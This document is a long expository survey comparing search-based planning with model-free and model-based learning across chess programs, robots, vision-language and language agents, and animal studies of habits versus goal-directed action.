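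They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. A player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against it.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

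The new network scored 2,299 in the same tournament, so it was stronger than either of AlphaZero's networks alone but weaker than AlphaZero with search. Stockfish, with the time limit used to produce the training data, scored 2,711. For each of the other two programs, search added at least 440 points to the score of its better network. Distillation can therefore produce a very strong player, but search still made a large difference in these comparisons.

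The network's skill also came from search, since Stockfish labeled its training data, which would have taken about 8,864 days on a single processor. Choosing a move without search also takes a fair amount of computation, because the network has to run about 30 times, once for each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues call it impractically slow for computer tournaments. Better design can reduce this computation. Ruoss and colleagues report that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela Chess Zero team, played better at a similar size while using less computation.

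Without search, the network had trouble finishing games it was winning. If several moves all had a predicted chance of winning close to 100%, it could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and make no progress. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by having Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had predicted chances above 99%. The program therefore used some search in positions where it was already far ahead.

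### When more planning stops helping

In recent experiments with learned models, the value of extra planning depended on the task and on how the agent used it. The planners in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* can search once at the start of an episode and carry out the whole plan, or search again during the episode. Searching again lets the agent correct its plan when events differ from the model's predictions. The table compares one large search with repeated small ones in two tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in PointMaze, it steers a point through a maze.

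| Method | Sequences scored per episode | Success on Push-T | Success on PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large search | 9,000 | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Repeated small searches | 1,920 | 36.1% | 89.6% |

On PointMaze, the agent did better with about a fifth of the computation. On Push-T, the large search did far better. Scoring more sequences doesn't fully explain this, because in a separate test where both methods scored the same number, a single search succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and repeated searches in 52. A single small search on Push-T succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Perhaps good pushes are hard to find by sampling, so a small search misses them, whereas a rough route through a maze is easy to find and correct along the way.

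With the larger search budget, replanning raised one model's success rate by 13.9 percentage points on PointMaze but only 0.7 on Push-T. Extra computation would therefore be better used for more frequent replanning on PointMaze and for wider search on Push-T.

Gains can also level off quickly. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) studies agents that must decide whether to act now or wait for better forecasts and risk losing the opportunity. Allowing up to 576 simulated steps per real decision improved results substantially, but doubling or quadrupling that limit brought no consistent further gain. The search ranks options by their results in simulations built from forecasts, and more simulation cannot correct a wrong forecast.

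*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) proposes a way to find the useful amount of planning for each system without changing the model or the planner's objective. The method runs the planner on the same test episodes with its full budget and with smaller ones, then counts the successes that become failures and the failures that become successes under each smaller budget. In 200 episodes, for example, a smaller budget might lose six successes and gain four, lowering the success rate by one percentage point. The method allows for uncertainty in these counts, picks a smaller budget that keeps the loss within a preset limit, and checks that budget on new episodes. The chosen budget applies only to that model and task.

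## Robots and language agents

In most of the experiments so far, a failed attempt wasted only the computation used to simulate it. But a robot that falls may break a motor, and a language agent that books the wrong flight may waste money. Learning from few samples therefore matters most for systems like these. They are also hard to compare, because two projects rarely share the same task, reward, starting position and controller.

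### Learning on a real robot

PILCO, a method first published in 2011, learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real moving cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe how it works:

1. The robot takes random actions and records what happens.
2. PILCO fits a model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is.
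3. It predicts the range of states that the current policy would lead to over the next few seconds, and adjusts the policy to lower the predicted cost.
4. The robot tries the new policy, adds the results to its data and returns to step 2.

A robot arm that cost about $370 learned in the same way to stack foam blocks from 230 seconds of experience, or 460 samples at two actions a second.

In a simulated version of the cart task, PILCO succeeded in 94.5% of tests when its model estimated uncertainty and in none when it did not. Random actions rarely bring the pole near the upright position, so at first the model has to extrapolate to that region. Without the uncertainty estimate, it predicts an essentially arbitrary path that never comes near the target, and PILCO gets no indication of how to improve. With the estimate, some of the predicted paths reach the target, which leads PILCO to try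 that region and collect data there.

PILCO needs a lot of computation to achieve this efficiency. *Model-based Path Integral Stochastic Control* (2014) found it the slowest of four methods on a simulated cart and pole, although it needed little data. The time PILCO takes to predict one step grows with the square of the number of samples. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximation at 300 samples. With 72,000 samples, each prediction would take 57,600 times as long as with 300.

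In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) describe how the A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in an hour. A walking robot can produce 72,000 samples in that time. The researchers used an earlier version of DreamerV3 and ran training and control in parallel. When they began pushing the robot with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

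In the same hour, the model-free method SAC learned to roll the robot over but not to make it stand or walk. Wu and colleagues also tested Dreamer on a robot arm that had to use camera images to move balls between two bins. After eight hours, Dreamer was moving about 2.5 balls a minute. Two model-free methods, Rainbow and PPO, learned only to pick up a ball and drop it back into the same bin.

Two months later, *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) showed that an A1 could learn to walk without a model in 20 minutes, from fewer than 20,000 samples. It succeeded in all four runs on flat ground and also learned on a foam mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a thick layer of bark. The method was a variant of SAC that made 20 updates, instead of one, to its value estimates after each real step. In simulation, SAC with more updates and no other change still needed about 30,000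 samples. Techniques that keep the value network stable, such as rescaling the numbers inside it, reduced the number of samples further.

The robot acted 20 times a second and needed 20 updates per action, or 400 updates a second. A laptop with one graphics processor could make 2,400. The researchers' best version in a different software library made only about 150, too few to keep up with the robot, so the efficiency of the program mattered as much as that of the algorithm.

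These results do not establish whether Dreamer or model-free learning needs fewer samples on this robot, because the tasks differed. Dreamer had to learn to get up, whereas Smith and colleagues used an existing policy to put their robot back on its feet. They also limited how far each joint could move, and their simulated robot made no progress without this limit. Wu and colleagues smoothed the motor commands to protect the hardware. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that this slows model-free learning, because the result of an action then depends on earlier actions. Dreamer's network keeps a memory of earlier steps, so the smoothing may have harmed SAC more than Dreamer. The two projects do show that SAC's failure was not a limit of model-free learning in general.

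### When engineers supply the model

Many walking robots are trained entirely in simulation. Engineers write a simulator that computes how the robot's body, motors and feet will move, train a policy in it with a model-free method, and copy the policy to the robot. Smith and colleagues compare several such projects with their own. Kumar and colleagues trained a controller for the A1 robot on 1.2 billion simulated samples, and Rudin and colleagues trained a walking policy for a larger robot, the ANYmal, in 20 minutes using many simulated copies of it.

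| Robot and task | Source of experience | Samples | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO: arm stacking blocks | Real | 460 | 230 seconds |
| Dreamer: A1 getting up and walking | Real | 72,000 | 1 hour |
| Smith and colleagues: A1 walking | Real | 20,000 | 20 minutes |
| Kumar and colleagues: A1 walking | Simulated | 1.2 billion | 24 hours |
| Rudin and colleagues: ANYmal walking | Simulated | 14.7 million | 20 minutes |

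Kumar's robot used 60,000 times as many samples as Smith's, but it could cross many kinds of terrain with a single policy, while Smith's robot learned on each surface separately.

Roboticists call this practice model-free because the learning algorithm treats the simulator as its environment and never predicts a next state. But the simulator is itself a model of the real robot and its surroundings, and all the experience came from it. By OpenAI's test, the system as a whole is closer to model-based. Engineers built the model so that the agent didn't have to learn one, and a count of real samples, which is zero here, leaves out the months they spent building and tuning it.

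A policy trained this way can also fail where the simulator differs from reality. Smith and colleagues chose a starting pose in simulation, then changed it because the real robot fell less often with its legs bent further. As a precaution, engineers commonly vary the simulated friction, weights and delays at random, so that the policy has to cope with a range of possible robots. But they still have to foresee what the robot will meet, because the policy gets no practice on conditions that nobody thought to simulate, such as loose bark a foot deep.

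### Models learned from recordings

Instead of writing a simulator, researchers can train a model to act as one, using recordings of other agents. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never acted in the game during training. It first learned to predict video from the players' actions, then to copy their actions and predict rewards. It then improved its policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts that began from recorded situations.

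Collecting a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 collected one in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier stage of the task, in 29%. A policy that started from Gemma 3, a network already trained on text and images, and then learned to copy the same players made the pickaxe in 11%. The two agents differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Dreamer 4's practice in the model. Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4 before and after that practice, and found that it made the agent more successful and faster.

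Learning from recordings did not reduce the amount of experience Dreamer 4 used. Its recordings contain about 183 million frames at 20 frames a second, whereas DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds within 100 million steps of its own play. Dreamer 4 did avoid letting a half-trained agent act, which would matter much more for a robot than for a game. Recordings are also easier to collect if most of them need no record of the actions. When Dreamer 4 had the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions gained 85% or 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure.

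Training used 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU processors, whereas Smith used a laptop. People who played inside the resulting model could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, but its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot recordings, and people could use it to control an imagined robot, but the researchers did not test a robot policy trained in the model.

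*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that controls real robot arms by planning as it acts. The model was first trained on video, then learned to predict how a robot's actions change the model's compact description of the scene. The robot receives a picture of the goal, searches for actions whose predicted result resembles that picture, acts and plans again. It worked in two laboratories with no further training in either. It reached a given position in every trial, and it picked up and placed two kinds of object in 80% and 65% of trials. When the task was only to grasp them, it succeeded in 65% and 25%. Each figure averages two sets of ten trials. The developers suggest training a policy inside the model to give the search a better starting point.

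The quality of the predictions limits this kind of planning. In the robot-arm tasks of *Slot-JEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2% of attempts. Replacing only the part that predicts the next state raised this to 58.3%. A model that represents the scene as separate objects reached 86.1%, and it raised the success rate for placing objects from V-JEPA 2.1's 0% to 76.7%.

Comparisons between planners and ordinary robot policies are less clear. *RoboJEPA* (2026) compares a planner that receives a picture of the finished task with policies that receive a written instruction. The picture contains more information, and someone has to place the object by hand before taking it. A difference in success could come from the form of the goal, the training data or the network as easily as from planning.

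### Robot policies that predict video

*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing family of robot policies that predict future video as well as actions. Given the current image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", the network predicts how the scene will look as the robot carries out the task, and produces movements to match. Unlike a tree search, these policies do not usually compare alternatives. Hou and colleagues count an instruction as a kind of action, so they call such a predictor a world model even if it never receives the robot's movements as input.

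Generating video takes time because the network must run repeatedly to turn random noise into future frames. Some designs in 2026 therefore train the policy to predict video but skip the prediction when the robot acts. The hope is that training has already given the network useful features, as it did for MR.Q.

In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing two policies with the same networks, data and training. The policies differed only in whether the part that chooses actions could read the part that predicts future frames. They then built Simple-WAM, a compromise that runs the video network once and leaves the future frames as noise.

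| Simulated test | Full video prediction | No prediction when acting | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% | – |
| Changed lighting, camera, layout and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, seen only on video | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Time per decision | 287 ms | 62 ms | 75 ms |

Dropping the prediction barely reduced performance on familiar tasks, which explains why earlier tests had supported dropping it. Performance fell when the robot faced something new. It fell most when the training data for a task consisted of videos without any record of the movements, because a policy that ignores the predicted future has almost no way to use what the video network learned from those videos.

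However, the useful information was in what the network computed on the way to a prediction, and the policy did not need finished images. When Zhou and colleagues stopped a fully predicting policy after the first of its ten passes, it kept nearly all of its advantage, and the other nine passes never added more than 1.8 percentage points. In one group of tasks, replacing the noise with zeros lowered success on new tasks from 97.2% to 9.8%, probably because the network had never seen such inputs in training.

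Results on a real two-armed robot were similar. When lighting, layout and background changed, Simple-WAM succeeded in 69.2% of trials and the policy without prediction in 25.2%. On a new task that both had seen only on video, the success rates were 87.8% and 10.0%. More robot data can also make a policy robust to changed conditions. In simulation, π0.5, which predicts no video but had trained on large collections of robot data, scored 84.4% under changed conditions, higher than Simple-WAM, but only 9.4% on the new tasks. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger networks or for policies trained on as much robot data as π0.5.

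Designers have a good reason to drop the prediction, since it slows each decision. *Privileged Foresight Distillation* (2026) measures 258 milliseconds per decision for a policy that generates no video and estimates that generating it would take 786 or 1,098 milliseconds, depending on the design. A robot can work with such delays because a decision usually covers a sequence of movements (32 in Zhou's tests), but it may be acting on an old image when someone moves the bowl. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) uses its predictor only in training and takes 85 milliseconds per decision. Adding a similar prediction task to the training of π0.5 lengthened its decisions by one millisecond, from 54 to 55.

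*JEPA Policy* (2026) presents a smaller network that learns to predict actions together with a compact description of the future. Each decision takes 20 milliseconds, and the network succeeded in 66.9% of trials on five real-robot tasks, against 18.7% to 54.7% for three other methods. Like training times, these figures are comparable only on matching hardware.

Other methods try to keep the prediction while using less computation. *iWAM* (2026) runs the video network once and uses its internal activity, much as Simple-WAM does. *GlanceWAM* (2026) runs slow predictions of the future alongside fast decisions about movement, and trains the policy on predictions of various ages so that it still works when a prediction is slightly out of date.

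### Language models and checkable answers

Language models can also learn by reinforcement learning, most easily on questions whose answers a program can check. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several solutions to the same problem. If a right solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and two out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right solution is then 0.75 above average, and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

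The method is model-free in the sense that it adjusts the policy directly from real rewards and never simulates an attempt. The label is less informative for mathematics than for robots, because adding a token to a text has an exactly known result, so there are no transitions to learn. The only unknown is whether the answer will be right, which the checking program determines.

Samples are also easy to collect in mathematics. A wrong solution does no harm, the language model can retry the same question immediately, and thousands of attempts can run in parallel. If training takes 100,000 attempts of one minute each, 1,000 copies of the model can finish in under two hours. If each attempt is instead an eight-hour project on a company's computer systems, the attempts add up to about 91 years, and the copies cannot all practise on the same live system. Each project may also end in a single reward,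 which does little to show which of its thousands of steps were good. Developers can build replicas of websites and software for practice, but these are hand-built simulators, with the same costs and the same gap from reality as those for robots.

### Does written reasoning count as planning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This takes computation but no new experience, so it counts as planning whenever it leads to a better choice. The reasoning is model-based if the agent predicts the result of an action and uses that prediction to choose. In Sokoban, for example, an agent might write that pushing a box to the right would trap it in a corner, and then choose another move. An agent that writes out a long multiplication also does extra computation, but it doesn't predict how its environment will respond to an action.

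Model-free training can produce a language agent that plans with a model, even though the training itself never uses one. This is because the training rewards whatever text comes before a right answer, including predictions of what an action will do. Reasoning before each action adds to decision-time computation. If an action takes 20 tokens to write and the agent reasons for 2,000 tokens first, it generates about 100 times as much text per action as it would without reasoning.

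Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, describe attempts to reduce computation by replacing written reasoning steps with predicted latent states, because text is slow to generate and each word carries little information. Two of these systems are for driving. LCDrive alternates between proposing actions and predicting their results as latent states before it commits to a path. FutureX runs its model only when the scene is complicated enough to require it.

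### Agents that practise in imagined states

*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) describes DWELL, a method that uses latent predictions to train an agent that takes images and written instructions as input. DWELL starts with Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter network that handles both text and images, leaves it unchanged, and adds two small sets of trainable weights. One set makes the network predict the next latent state after an action, and the other makes it choose actions. The agent collects real experience, improves its predictions, and then trains its policy on short simulated rollouts, usually of three or four steps. When it acts in the real environment, it uses the policy without simulating anything.

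Li, Bai and colleagues compared DWELL with two model-free methods, PPO and GRPO, and with LeWorldModel, which also trains the policy on latent predictions but does not share its latent states with the policy. All four used the same network and the same amount of real interaction. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | LeWorldModel | DWELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
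| Sokoban | 29% | 21% | 44% | 53% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) | 22% | 19% | 29% | 51% |
| Navigation (finding objects indoors) | 28% | 73% | 29% | 39% |
| PrimitiveSkill (controlling a robot arm) | 7% | 17% | 4% | 21% |
| EB-ALFRED (household tasks) | 6% | 10% | 13% | 18% |

DWELL did best in the two grid puzzles, where a move can ruin the position several steps later. GRPO was far ahead in Navigation. Li, Bai and colleagues suggest that the current view there often shows which way to go, so prediction adds little.

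The last two rows are weaker evidence. For PrimitiveSkill, the paper lists DWELL's average as 28%, but its scores on the four component tasks average 21%, and according to the text, GRPO did slightly better. GRPO's whole score came from one of those tasks, which it apparently solved in two training runs and never in the third. In EB-ALFRED, each test had only 20 episodes. DWELL also started by copying scripted demonstrations there, and collected no new experience while improving its policy.

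DWELL used fewer GPU-hours than PPO or GRPO for the same training schedule, so using a model saved computation as well as real experience here. This may be because imagined steps don't require processing new images. DWELL also used 38% to 58% fewer GPU-hours than AdaWorld, a model that generates an image of each predicted state. LeWorldModel needed even less computation than DWELL but was less successful.

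Tests that change one part of DWELL are more informative than the ranking. When the researchers stopped updating the predictor during training, the agent soon stopped improving, because its policy had begun to reach situations that the old data did not cover. When they gave the predictor and the policy separate latent states, with a learned translation between them, success in Sokoban fell from 53% to 38%. LeWorldModel also needs such a translation, so some of DWELL's lead over it may not come from better predictions.

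All this evidence comes from one small network in simulated environments. The paper reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2025, averaged 60% on the five tasks without any training on them, compared with 38% for DWELL. A team that wants the best agent might gain more from a stronger starting network than from either kind of reinforcement learning.

*JEPA-ICL* (2026) tests planning at the moment of action more directly. Its robot policy follows written instructions and can base its movements on a plan made of latent states. On 50 two-armed tasks, the same policy succeeded in 37.4% of trials with the plan and 35.6% without it. This gain of 1.8 percentage points is much smaller than the 12.8-point gap between JEPA-ICL and VLA-JEPA, a rival policy that differs from it in more than the plan.

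## Experiments on animals: habits and goal-directed action

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists believed that learning only strengthened links between stimuli and responses. Edward Tolman argued instead that rats learn a map of their surroundings. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes how rats that had explored a maze without finding any food later learned the route to food faster than rats new to the maze. They had evidently learned something about the maze without being rewarded.

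Maze results have other possible explanations, because rats may have special mechanisms for finding their way or may simply approach things they associate with food. Later researchers therefore used levers instead.

### Making the reward unattractive

The outcome-devaluation experiment has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect food from a tray.
2. The experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of it or by pairing it with a drug that causes illness. The rat has no access to the lever during this stage.
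3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

Experimenters withhold the food because, if the disliked food arrived after each press, the rat could learn by trial and error to stop. Without the food, the rat can connect the lever with the food's new value only if it knows that pressing produces that food. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if it drops and habitual if it continues as before. The corridor agent faced the same test when the door stopped giving a reward.

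Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last phase of training, a press earned a drink only after an unpredictable interval that averaged 30 seconds. Some mice spent two days on this schedule and others seven. Each mouse then drank freely of the flavour it had worked for before one test, and of the other flavour before another, so that it was full both times. The mice that had spent two days on the schedule pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while those that had spent seven days pressed about equally in both tests.

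The mice with more training also did worse when pressing delayed the drink. Manusky and colleagues delivered a free drink every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The mice with more training kept pressing and so received fewer drinks.

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) collected the main findings from earlier experiments, mostly on rats. The dorsolateral striatum is part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the prelimbic cortex is part of the rat's prefrontal cortex.

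| Condition | Does devaluing the food reduce the action? |
|---|---|
| Moderate training, one lever and one food | Yes |
| Long training, one lever and one food | No |
| Long training, two actions that earn two different foods | Yes |
| Long training, entering the food tray instead of pressing | Yes, on thinner evidence |
| Long training, damaged dorsolateral striatum | Yes |
| Moderate training, damaged prelimbic cortex | No |

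The effects of brain damage suggest that two separate mechanisms can each control lever pressing on its own. After long training, Manusky and colleagues used a drug to silence the dorsolateral striatum only during the tests, and the mice became sensitive to devaluation again. The mice had therefore kept their knowledge of what pressing produced, even though it had stopped guiding their behavior.

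### Letting the more certain system act

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs a model-based and a model-free controller side by side and follows whichever has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Here, an action's value is the probability that it will eventually lead to a reward.

The model-based controller estimates where each action leads and which states bring a reward. It values a lever press by searching a small tree of possible futures, in which pressing delivers food to the tray and entering the tray then obtains the food. A single new observation can change every value at once. The model-free controller stores, or "caches", its values and learns them by a form of Q-learning, so new information about the food spreads back to the value of pressing the lever slowly, as it did along the corridor.

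Each controller keeps a probability distribution over each value, and the variance of that distribution measures its uncertainty. Because the world may change, both controllers gradually discount old observations, so uncertainty never falls to zero. A real tree of futures is too large to search completely, so Daw and colleagues penalize the tree search by adding "computational noise" to its estimate at every step, whereas looking up a cached value adds no noise.

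The invented variances below show how this produces the pattern. Each search step adds 0.002 to the variance, and valuing a lever press takes one more step than valuing entry to the tray.

| Situation | Tree search: limited data + noise | Cached value | Which controls the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate training | 0.010 + 0.004 = 0.014 | 0.030 | Tree search |
| Lever, long training | 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.006 | 0.005 | Cached value |
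| Tray, long training | 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004 | 0.005 | Tree search |
| Lever, long training, two actions and two foods | 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008 | 0.012 | Tree search |

Early on, tree search is more certain because it makes better use of scarce data. Long training narrows that advantage until the noise in tree search outweighs it, unless the action is close to the reward. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so data stay scarce enough to favour tree search. Devaluation changes only the values computed by tree search, so the rat adjusts only when tree search is in control. Simulations by Daw and colleagues reproduced the effects of longer training, closeness to the reward and a second action. They did not simulate brain damage, but they assumed two separate controllers partly because either can still act when the other is damaged.

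Daw and colleagues assumed this noise and did not measure it in any animal. They aimed to match the pattern of results, not the exact rates of pressing. Without the noise, tree search would stay more certain throughout and habits would never take over. Imperfect search could therefore explain habits, but the model is not evidence that search in a rat's brain is noisy enough to do so.

It also treats the computational cost of planning as a loss of accuracy. In this account, both controllers evaluate every choice, so a rat acting from habit saves neither time nor effort.

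### Thinking only when it pays

In the model of Daw and colleagues, planning never stops. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) objected to this in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Rats often pause where a maze divides and look back and forth before choosing, and they do so less as they gain practice. This suggests that rats plan at first and later stop, which ought to make them faster.

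Keramati and colleagues proposed that an animal should deliberate about an action only if

expected gain from knowing its true value > average reward per second × seconds of thinking

The right-hand side is the reward the animal could have earned in the time it spends thinking. Information from a search has value only if it could change the animal's choice. The left-hand side depends only on the stored values and their uncertainty, so the animal can decide whether to search without searching first.

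Suppose a rat's stored estimate for pressing a lever is 10 units of reward, but the true value is equally likely to be 6 or 14. Its alternative is worth 8. If thinking reveals that pressing is worth 14, the rat gains nothing, because it would have pressed anyway. If thinking reveals that pressing is worth 6, the rat can switch and gain 2. The expected gain from thinking is therefore 1 unit. If thinking takes two seconds and the rat earns 0.2 units a second on average, it forgoes 0.4 units by thinking. This is less than the expected gain, so the rat should think.

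After long training, the rat's estimate has narrowed to either 9 or 11. Both are better than 8, so the expected gain from deliberating is zero and the rat presses at once. If an experimenter has meanwhile made the food unattractive, the rat will still press, because this devaluation has not changed its stored estimates.

The result is different if the alternative is a second lever also worth 9 or 11. If the rat learns that the lever it was about to press is worth 9, it can gain 1 on average by switching. The expected gain from deliberating is 0.5, still more than the cost of 0.4, so the rat keeps deliberating however long it trains, provided some uncertainty remains.

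In simulations, the rule produced goal-directed pressing after 40 training trials and habitual pressing after 240, and thinking time fell to zero after about 100. It also predicted that a habitual rat would start deliberating again during the test. The average reward falls when no food arrives, so the rat forgoes less reward by taking time to think.

Keramati and colleagues compared their predictions with those of Daw and colleagues and those of an older account by Anthony Dickinson. In Dickinson's account, pressing stays goal-directed as long as the animal notices that pressing faster brings more food. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer sees how changing its rate affects the food it gets.

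| After long training with | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions available together, same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two actions available together, different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions available together, foods of clearly different value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

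In 2011, they knew of no experiments on the two cases where the predictions differ.

Time spent thinking should mean more missed food when food comes often. More recently, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of food frequency in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*. They trained rats on two levers that appeared in turn and earned different foods. Food became available about every 15 seconds for one group and every 90 seconds for the other. After 15 sessions, only the group with infrequent food was sensitive to devaluation. But the group with frequent food had also earned about 1,400 rewards, compared with 470 for the other group. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with these totals swapped, both groups were sensitive.

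Pressing therefore became insensitive to devaluation only when rewards were both frequent and numerous. Keramati and colleagues' rule could explain this, since an animal misses more rewards while thinking when rewards are frequent, and its stored values become more certain as rewards accumulate. Daw and colleagues simulated discrete trials without a clock, so their model does not account for rewards per second. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that frequent rewards strengthen both kinds of control more quickly. The evidence is fairly weak. Each group in the first experiment had 12 rats, and the difference between the groups' responses to devaluation was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

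### How reliable is the effect of long training?

Some rats remain goal-directed after far more training than these experiments used. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had drunk alcohol beforehand. Their reward depended on the number of presses, so pressing faster earned more. Researchers generally find that such schedules produce habits less readily than schedules based on time. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) notes that many studies have failed to produce habits through extensive training. However, its example is an experiment with two actions and two foods, where all three accounts predict goal-directed behaviour.

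These accounts have more difficulty explaining behavior at the start of training. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats on a time-based schedule were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training, but not after 2 or 16. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which rats on a schedule with infrequent rewards also became sensitive only with prolonged training. In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, tree search was more certain from the beginning. Keramati and colleagues assume that deliberation reveals an action's true value, but acknowledge that this assumption fails when the animal has not yet learned what its actions do.

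Attempts to turn people's actions into habits by long training have often failed too, including in the five experiments reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests that some apparent habits in such experiments come from faulty devaluation. If the reward is still attractive, even a perfect planner will keep working for it. In animal experiments, researchers can guard against this by checking that the animals refuse the food. In Hu and colleagues' third experiment, the rats had stopped eating the devalued pellets by the end of the treatment.

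Even when devaluation works, researchers infer a habit from the absence of a change in behavior. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that a rat may also keep pressing because it is confused, has forgotten which food the lever delivers, or cannot combine that knowledge with its new dislike of the food. This is a particular problem in studies of brain damage, because a rat that ignores devaluation after losing its prelimbic cortex may have fallen back on habit or may be planning badly.

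### Habits that store no value

Daw et al. and Keramati et al. both assume that a habit rests on a stored estimate of future reward. Others think that an animal can form a habit just by repeating an action. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al. (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found evidence for such a process in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and earned water by going to the correct port, left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low.

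Neuroscientists have long linked dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, to the difference between expected and actual reward. Greenstreet and colleagues found this pattern in one part of the striatum. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and the size of the reward made no significant difference. The response shrank as the mouse learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. One would expect both changes if the signal measured how far the mouse's action differed from its usual one in that situation.

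Suppose a mouse's habit of going left when it hears a high tone has a strength of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the mouse goes left, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the strength rises to 0.64, whether or not the mouse gets water. Q-learning would raise the value of going left only if the result were better than expected.

To test whether the dopamine signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice gradually came to favour the stimulated choice, but the stimulation did not make them more likely to choose it on the same trial. Triggering dopamine when the outcome arrived had no effect.

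In a simulation, a controller that learned only by repeating its own choices went on choosing at random instead of finding the right answer. Adding it to a controller that learned from rewards made learning faster, because it strengthened choices that the reward-based controller had already begun to favour. Similarly, silencing the tail of the striatum in mice had no significant effect early in training, but it had a growing effect once the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials.

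*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (2020) presents a related theory in which the habit system learns to copy the goal-directed system. AlphaZero similarly trains its network to reproduce the results of its search. In this theory, the habit system learns good choices without storing how much reward they bring.

An animal with this kind of habit is still model-free, because it follows a stored policy and predicts no future states. Under this theory, however, habits do not work like Q-learning. Balleine and Dezfouli describe a finding that gives the theory some support. When each press does deliver the devalued food, even well-trained rats quickly stop pressing. If researchers damage or silence the brain regions behind goal-directed control, rats keep pressing for longer, even when they will not eat the food. This persistence fits a habit built on repetition, because a cached value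 should fall with every unwanted pellet.

### Habits as parts of a plan

Balleine and Dezfouli question whether habits and planning compete. In their account, movements such as approaching the lever, pressing it, going to the tray and entering it become a single unit with practice. A goal-directed process decides whether to start the sequence, which then runs without further evaluation. The animal saves computation by making one decision instead of four, but it cannot react to changes partway through. A robot that carries out a whole plan without replanning has the same weakness.

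In one experiment, rats sometimes pressed a lever and went straight to the food tray, and sometimes pressed without going to the tray. Devaluing the food reduced pressing overall, but it had less effect on the full sequence of pressing and going to the tray. That sequence made up a larger share of all presses on the lever for the devalued food.

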